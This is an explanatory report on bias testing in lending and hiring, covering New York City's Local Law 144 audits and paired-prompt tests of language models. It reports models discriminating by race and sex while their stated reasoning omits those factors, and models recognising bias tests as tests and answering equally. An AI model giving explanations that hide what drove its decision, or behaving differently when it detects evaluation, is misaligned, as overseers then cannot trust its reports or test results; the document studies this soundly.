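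When no equally good alternative exists, reducing the gap makes some other result worse. Meursault (2022) found that separate credit cut-offs for lower-income neighbourhoods narrowed the gap between areas but meant that more people who would default were classed as good risks, which can hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. More sophisticated models reduced this trade-off, so a developer should try to improve the model before concluding that narrowing the gap would do too much harm.

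### Testing without knowing who is in which group

Every parity test requires the tester to know which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have this information. The test is still needed when race is removed from a model's inputs, because a postcode or job history can carry much of the same information. Lenders check inputs for such proxies, but only comparing results across groups shows whether the model as a whole disadvantages one of them.

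US lenders generally lack their customers' self-reported race, except for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. They usually estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Errors in these estimates can hide bias. Suppose a system approves 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76, and the two groups are the same size. If the method randomly assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the tester will see approval rates of 47.6% and 40.4%, a ratio of 0.85, and the system will pass the four-fifths rule. Real errors depend on names and neighbourhoods, so they are not random and could also exaggerate a gap. A tester can check whether the errors shrink or exaggerate the gap on a smaller sample of people who have stated their race.

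Black, Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators' acceptance of these estimates has given lenders a reason not to ask for the real information. Companies also worry that holding that information will create legal risk. One lawyer said that testing when no law requires it could also create legal risk, presumably because the results might become evidence against the company.

Information about disability and health is even harder to collect, because a company can't infer it from a surname or address, and people have good reasons not to tell a lender or employer. A company may therefore have tested carefully for bias by race and sex but have no evidence about how its system treats disabled applicants. It could recruit volunteers who agree to share the information for a test, or ask a third-party tester to hold the information and return only totals for each group. EU law allows some processing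 of sensitive data to check for bias, under strict conditions.

Many US lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build their models, for fear that using it in development would count as disparate treatment, so a separate team runs the tests. One engineer described builders who were told to change a model but didn't see the analysis that would have told them how. Another institution gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can use it, because enough runs could expose the underlying data. The limit also gives builders less opportunity to keep adjusting a model until it happens to pass.

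## What New York City's published bias audits show

Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021, made New York City the first place in the world to require employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The published audits show what parity tests look like when companies have to disclose the results.

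### What the law requires

DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, says an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. *NYC Local Law 144*, a summary by DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits, says the notice must tell applicants, among other things, which qualifications the tool assesses, what data it uses and how to request an alternative process. However, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that an employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

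The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, even though the score will decide many close cases. In its comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society supported the law but objected that the draft defined the tools too narrowly.

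The auditor reports each group's selection rate if the tool picks candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the median if the tool gives scores. The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, race and the two combined, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result, keep using the tool and still comply. News coverage in 2023 suggested otherwise. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" or "is free from racial and gender bias". Other discrimination laws still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, which does not enforce Local Law 144, enforces the local ones.

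### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether most of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the audit somewhere hard to find, or have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

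Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes only what the public can know about an employer's conduct. Investigators can count the employers that have visibly complied but not those that have failed to comply, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of two employers using the same model, the law can require an audit from only one because the other gives the model's score slightly less weight.

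Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish, so the published audits probably show less bias than is typical of the tools in use across the city.

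### What the 116 audits report

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and her colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public archive, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report named one, one type of job. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap suggests evasion but does not measure it.

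Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. Gerchick and colleagues also treated the figures for sex, race and the combination as separate sets of results, and found that 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest followed no clear pattern.

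Wright and colleagues' smaller collection seems to give a much rosier picture, because 96% of its 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

Chance alone can produce a low ratio, especially in a small group, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools are biased. A low ratio is a reason to look at more data, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

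Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The law compares each group with the most favoured one, so the ratio can never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that was not the most favoured. Comparing with a group that has a lower selection rate raises every ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 against the first but 0.90 against the second.

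For two of the tools, being selected was bad for the applicant. One, from the testing company HackerRank, detects plagiarism, so a high selection rate means the software flagged more of the group for plagiarism. Gerchick and colleagues excluded both tools from their analysis of the ratios.

### Whose decisions went into the figures

An audit should use historical data, which are records of the tool's real decisions about candidates. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which is data from any other source. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. It was unclear which the other 9% used.

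At least one audit that used test data created applicants' scores with a random number generator. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whether or not the tool is biased. In another audit, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. A newly built tool has no historical data, so an audit before its first use has to rely on test data, and the law sets few requirements for the quality of that data.

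Another weakness of historical data is that pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and each may then publish the pooled result. Suppose one employer's settings lead the tool to select 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. At the other employers in the pool, it selects 900 of 1,800 men and 900 of 1,800 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, so the ratio is 0.96. The first employer can post that figure on its website and comply with the law.

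Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the clothing chain Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with many identical figures, probably because the audits shared some underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers is legal and can make sense, since a small employer may have too few applicants for its own test. But a pooled audit is evidence about the tool's average effect across employers, while an applicant needs to know its effect at a particular employer.

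Using the median as the cutoff causes a similar problem for tools that give scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's. Few employers with many applicants can interview half of them, so the audit often measures selection at a cutoff that employers don't use.

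The researchers also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, and could not identify the job in 62%. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, nobody could tell whether a change from 2023 to 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

### What missing data can hide

Applicants may decline to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. Several lacked it for more than half of the applicants. Auditors leave these people out when they calculate the ratios, though they have to state how many they left out.

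Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far off the published ratios could be. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of those the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

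The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most favoured group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose that a tool selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and that the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The bounds are

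Lower: 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33, and 0.33 ÷ 0.50 = 0.67

Upper: 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50, and 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67, a clear failure under the four-fifths rule, to 1, which is perfect equality.

The bounds are almost useless for very small groups. If an audit covers four Native Hawaiian applicants, two of whom the tool selected, and the race of 50 other applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

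Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The lower bound assumes that all the people with missing data belong to one group, which they concede is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these people have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. In the worked example, if the tool also assessed 100 men, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would be women under this second assumption, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

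Neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased. Both lower bounds assume that the tool rejected every group member whose race was unknown, which will rarely be true, so even the 28% is only the share of ratios that could be too low. The milder assumption may also be wrong, because people who don't disclose their race may differ from those who do. The safest conclusion is that many of the reassuring ratios are compatible with a serious disparity.

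Auditors could narrow the range with little extra effort, because the employer knows how the tool treated the people whose sex or race is missing. If the tool rejected all 20 unknown applicants in the example, the women's ratio could be no higher than 0.8, assuming the men's rate stays at 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report selection rates for people who did not disclose their group, which the law doesn't require.

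Companies nevertheless made confident claims based on such audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public summary omitted the number of applicants in each group and the number with missing data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

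### How the city has enforced the law

For its first two years the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. Applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit unless they know that the employer uses a tool and that its score carries enough weight for the law to apply.

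In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the review on the blog of DCI, an auditor with a commercial interest in the law. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring tools. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story, reports that the department received two complaints during the period reviewed.

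The state Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

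None of the 17 potential violations has been proved, but the comparison is still damaging because both sides looked at the same companies. The comparison can't be extended to other employers, because the department took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. All 32 had therefore at least tried to comply in public, and the review contains almost no evidence about the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

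The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since an agency that waits for complaints about a hidden practice will see little evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint tracking and technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

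Lawyers expect the department to become stricter under Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, no fines under Local Law 144 appear to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

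### The case for the law and how to repair it

City officials have defended the law's light touch as deliberate. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Levine's predecessor told the City Council that the department wanted to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants, and described an "education-first approach". She also noted that the law was novel, left its central audit undefined, and came with no new resources or expertise in AI or discrimination. These reasons help explain the weak enforcement, but they are a weaker justification for it.

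A stronger defence is that the law has produced evidence that did not exist before. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors and making more information public. Companies published ratios below 0.8 in more than half of the audits, so they were not using the audits purely as advertising. The lack of a required score also has some merit. A legal minimum of 0.8 would give employers and auditors another reason to choose data and comparison groups that produce a passing score, and the published audits show how much freedom they have to make those choices.

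Publishing audits is supposed to help job seekers avoid employers with biased tools and embarrass vendors into improving. Job seekers can't do much with audits they cannot find or interpret, and many cannot afford to turn down a job over an impact ratio. The pressure on companies may be more effective. Columbia News Service found that some employers had avoided the tools because of the law. Applicants gain from this only if the recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and no law requires employers to publish audits of recruiters.

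Levine himself doubts that disclosure does much to help people who face powerful companies. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), a speech about personalised prices and wages, he argued for clear rules and vigorous enforcement instead. He was not discussing Local Law 144, but his objection applies to it, because the law requires employers to publish any disparity but not to reduce it.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws of this kind. The main ones address faults they found in the published audits.

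| Fault | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Audits are scattered across websites, and new ones replace old ones | Employers submit every audit to a permanent public archive |
| Versions, dates and data periods are missing | One standard format that computers can read |
| Audits cover only race and sex | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy |
| Ratios leave out people whose group is unknown | Report how the tool treated them, and publish bounds |
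| Pooled data and the median hide what one employer does | Explain where the data came from, and report gaps at every score level |
| Auditors decide for themselves what "passed" means | Published rules for reaching a conclusion |
| Employers risk little by publishing nothing | Registration of an audit before the tool is used, with visible penalties |

The archive and the standard format would be cheap, and would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent. Employers already have all the records they would need to report on people with missing data. Adding disability would be much harder, because missing data would be an even bigger problem than it is for race.

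The City Council is considering a narrower change. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in May, to create an office of AI oversight inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. The portal would deal with the misdirected phone calls, but applicants would still have to suspect a violation before they could report it.

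Even compulsory registration would miss employers that have decided the law does not cover their tools. To reach them, the city would have to widen the law's definition, as Data & Society wanted, or make every employer list the screening tools it uses and explain why it considers any of them exempt.

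## Changing one personal detail and comparing the answers

Perturbation testing means changing one personal detail in a case and checking whether the output changes. For example, a developer can give a hiring tool the same CV twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and compare the answers. New York's audits require records of real decisions and each applicant's race and sex, which a developer with a new tool doesn't have, but perturbation testing can be done without them.

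Economists developed this method to study human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs under distinctively Black or distinctively white names. The CVs with white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer.

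Those researchers could not send one recruiter the same CV under two names, because the recruiter would have noticed. A language model has no access to the previous CV unless the developer adds a memory, so testers can give it both versions and compare the answers directly.

### How the test works

The tester starts with a template case, such as a real CV without its name, and makes versions that differ in one personal detail. A version can state the detail outright ("the applicant is a 60-year-old woman") or imply it through a name, a pronoun or membership of a club. The system judges each version separately. The tester repeats this for *n* cases and averages the differences:

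average gap = sum of (answer to version A − answer to version B) ÷ *n*

With yes-or-no answers, only the pairs that got different answers affect the gap. If the system accepts only version A in *b* pairs and only version B in *c* pairs, then

average gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether to interview the people in 24,024 matched pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The standard check for chance in such data is McNemar's test:

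(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers used each job advertisement for four pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent, but the result held when they treated each advertisement as a single observation.

Matched pairs need far fewer cases than a comparison of two separate groups. Suppose a tester changes only the applicant's gender on 1,000 CVs, and the tool's answer changes in 6% of the pairs. The standard error of the gap in acceptance rates is about 0.8 percentage points. If the tester instead compared 1,000 men with 1,000 different women, and the tool accepted about half of each group, the standard error would be 2.2 points, because the men and women would also differ in their qualifications.

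Testers need many names, since any single name can have its own associations. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a common way to choose them. It uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, taken from lists that researchers built from voter registrations and mortgage records. The surnames are common and, in US census data, strongly associated with one racial group.

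Because a model's answers are partly random, one pair with different answers doesn't show that the name caused the difference. Testers can run some cases twice unchanged to see how often the answer changes anyway. If the system compares two applicants side by side, their order matters too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

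This method is useful before release because it needs no ground truth. Testers don't have to know whether an applicant would have done the job well, because the right answer should be the same for both versions. They also don't need real applicants or their personal data. However, the test doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, so a tool that rejects everybody would pass. It also works only where the changed detail should make no difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the method to medicine, where a patient's sex can be a proper reason for different advice, so testers there have to choose cases where sex should not affect the advice.

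### Models that looked fair until the prompt became realistic

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of this kind on language models. It used a language model to help write 70 scenarios in which an organisation might let a model make a decision about a person. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave favourable answers more often to women, non-binary people and non-white people in some settings, and less often to older people. The gaps shrank considerably when the prompt stated that discrimination is illegal, or asked the model to consider how to avoid discrimination before deciding. A developer could reasonably have concluded that adding a sentence or two to the prompt would fix the problem.

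Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that fix works in conditions closer to real hiring. They told each model to act as a screening agent and gave it 111 real IT CVs under names that suggested the applicant was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and they averaged the results across the four.

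With simple prompts, the instructions against bias worked. The four open models tested, from Google's Gemma family and the French company Mistral, all had racial gaps of less than two percentage points. The researchers then kept those instructions but added details an employer might include: the company's name, the location, and a description of its culture from the public careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

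The largest gap in any condition was 12 percentage points, and the gaps always favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men. The gaps by sex were generally smaller. A 12-point gap can fail the four-fifths rule, for example if a tool selects 50% of one group for interviews and 38% of the other.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason step by step before answering, the racial gap under Meta's details disappeared. It came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

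Taking names off the CVs would not have solved the problem. In another experiment, the researchers added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white and in the same cities (Georgetown and Emory). The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal prestige as well as race, so this experiment alone is weaker evidence of racial bias.

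A reviewer would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations either. The researchers looked closely at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex as a factor. An employer who checks a sample of explanations and finds only sensible remarks about skills and experience therefore learns very little about whether the model discriminates.

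What did work was editing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* in which the model represents race. They also found the midpoint *m* between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation *v* with

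*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*) *u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. Every applicant then sits at the midpoint, and the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The same edit for sex used its own direction. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college experiment, which suggests that race really was behind most of that result. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point and the two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Only someone with access to the inside of a model can make this repair, which rules out most companies that rent one over the internet.

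### What a clean result on a simple test is worth

Given Karvonen and Marks's findings, a test that finds no bias with a short, generic prompt is little evidence of how the system will behave with other prompts. A deployer should test the system with the exact instructions, company text, answer format and selection threshold it will use, and test again whenever any of these changes. A vendor that sells one model to a hundred employers, each with its own careers page, can't rely on a single test for all of them.

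The test CVs should include plenty of borderline applicants, because those are the decisions a small bias can change. If a system accepts or rejects nearly every applicant, the test can show almost no gap, as would have happened with Claude Sonnet 4 under the top-10% rule.

The study is limited because it used CVs from only one occupation, left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screening tool would be given, and compared only two races and two sexes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating it in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using CVs from the same project paired with a software engineering job. They had language models propose details that might sway a decision, create the altered versions and test them on up to 1,336 applications. Of the seven models they tested, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, in both cases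 without giving sex or race as a reason.

These gaps were 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 in the original study, probably partly because the models reasoned before answering, which also reduced the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Arcuschin and colleagues also found bias in favour of women and minorities in tests of loan and university applications, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on one set of CVs. But they did not compare simple prompts with realistic ones, so the evidence that company details bring out the bias still comes mainly from the original study, which tested models that are now more than a year old.

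### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Several studies from 2026 used much larger samples and reached different conclusions. Gao and colleagues put the same interview question to 14 models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models estimate what salary an applicant would earn. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran had five newer models rate, shortlist and rank applicants, and ran similar tests on loans and emergency medicine.

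| Study | Models | Size | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Seven main models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 111 CVs | Women and Black applicants, by up to 12 points with realistic prompts |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 1,336 applications | Women and Black applicants, by 3 to 5 points, in most models |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 24,024 pairs for race, 48,048 for sex | White applicants by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
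| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | The same for each model | Black applicants by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8, or nobody |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions | Men, whose estimated salaries were 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests | Nobody, after correction for the number of comparisons |

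Part of the explanation is that models have changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced the prejudices in its training text, that developers overcorrected when they trained later models to avoid discrimination, and that the newest models are moving towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account: GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. However, the early part of the trend depends on GPT-3.5 alone. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and non-white people, so the developer's training choices may matter more than the year. US employment law protects men and white applicants too, though a developer whose critics complain mostly about discrimination against women and minorities may not worry about overcorrecting.

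The result also depends on what the model is asked to do. Vohra and Ravikiran point to a 2024 study in which the same groups gained when models chose between candidates and lost when models assigned salaries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites earlier work in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The paper suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how testers frame the task and on gendered wording in the job advertisement. A tool that invites more women to interviews but recommends lower pay for them would look biased against men in a test of interview decisions and against women in a test of salary recommendations.

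Studies also differ in how much they change. Besides changing the name, Keita and colleagues gave the female versions "Mrs." or "Ms.", female pronouns and words such as "understanding" and "people manager", and gave the male versions words such as "technical lead". They did this because real CVs and references often describe men and women differently. But a recruiter might pay a technical lead more for reasons unrelated to sex, so the full salary gap does not measure the effect of being a woman.

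To separate the two influences, the researchers tested four models on 300 CVs, using the same descriptions for both sexes. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three models when the models played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised it in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

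The design of the test can have as large an effect as race. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups, and none was significant after correction. For shortlisting, the estimated gap was 0.2 percentage points. In rankings, being listed first helped an applicant about as much as being in the most favoured group, or more. In a side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a large penalty for Black names, but the researchers then noticed that those names were on different applications from the white names. When they compared comparable applications, the penalty nearly disappeared.

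Their null result is stronger than most because they checked how small a bias the test could detect. When they added an artificial bias of 0.50 rank positions to the data, the analysis measured it as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect added biases of 0.10 or less. The result therefore makes a large bias unlikely for these models and prompts. However, the prompts were minimal, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair on similarly simple prompts.

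The same study shows that a bias test can be too obvious to be useful. When the researchers listed four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but they do make this version of the test useless. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, that share fell to 2%, and only these disguised rankings could show whether race made a difference.

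### Objections to the method

Research that Keita and colleagues cite found that Americans infer education, income and citizenship from names, as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design cannot separate race from class. A model that treats two sets of names differently might therefore be responding to apparent poverty rather than race. The harm still falls mostly on one racial group either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the right fault. Testers can compare names of the same race with different class associations. They can also state the applicant's race outright, but models may be more careful when a prompt mentions race directly than when they infer it.

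Some cues are also too weak for the test to work. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each completed CV. The models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but white applicants only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test that finds no gap should include evidence that the system detected the detail.

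Changing one trait and leaving the rest can also produce an unlikely combination of traits. An automatic editor used by Arcuschin and colleagues gave a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. A model's response to such a rare combination may not show how it treats most Hindus or most people named Garcia. The researchers used another language model to check for edits that changed more than they should, and discarded 42% of the proposed details as a result. The check's ratings were within one point of human raters' scores 80% of the time, so some bad cases probably got through.

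The most serious objection is that a system can treat every matched pair identically and still produce very unequal results. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally capable women apply for a job. The screening tool ignores names and sex, but it accepts 50% of applicants with unbroken careers and only 10% of those who have taken a year or more off work. Of the women, 400 have taken such a break, often to look after children, compared with 100 of the men.

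| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken career | 900, of whom 450 accepted | 600, of whom 300 accepted |
| Career break | 100, of whom 10 accepted | 400, of whom 40 accepted |
| Selection rate | 46% | 34% |

Swapping the names on all 2,000 CVs would not change any answers, so the tool would get a perfect score in a perturbation test, yet its impact ratio is 34 ÷ 46, or 0.74. In legal terms, the test detects something close to disparate treatment but not disparate impact. A tool that marks women down could also select men and women at equal rates if the women who applied were better qualified. A developer therefore needs to compare both the answers within matched pairs and the selection and error rates between groups.

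### Paired prompts about politics

Developers use a similar design to test chatbots for political bias, changing the political side of a request instead of the name on a CV. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the same request for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether both were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the tested model refused to answer.

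| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

These models are from 2025. Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no standing instructions, so the comparison was not quite equal. The company acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

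Having a company's model grade its own answers raises a concern, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too. The two graders' ratings of even-handedness matched 92% of the time and differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. More testing cannot settle whether such a pair shows bias, because that is a judgement about the standard.

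OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

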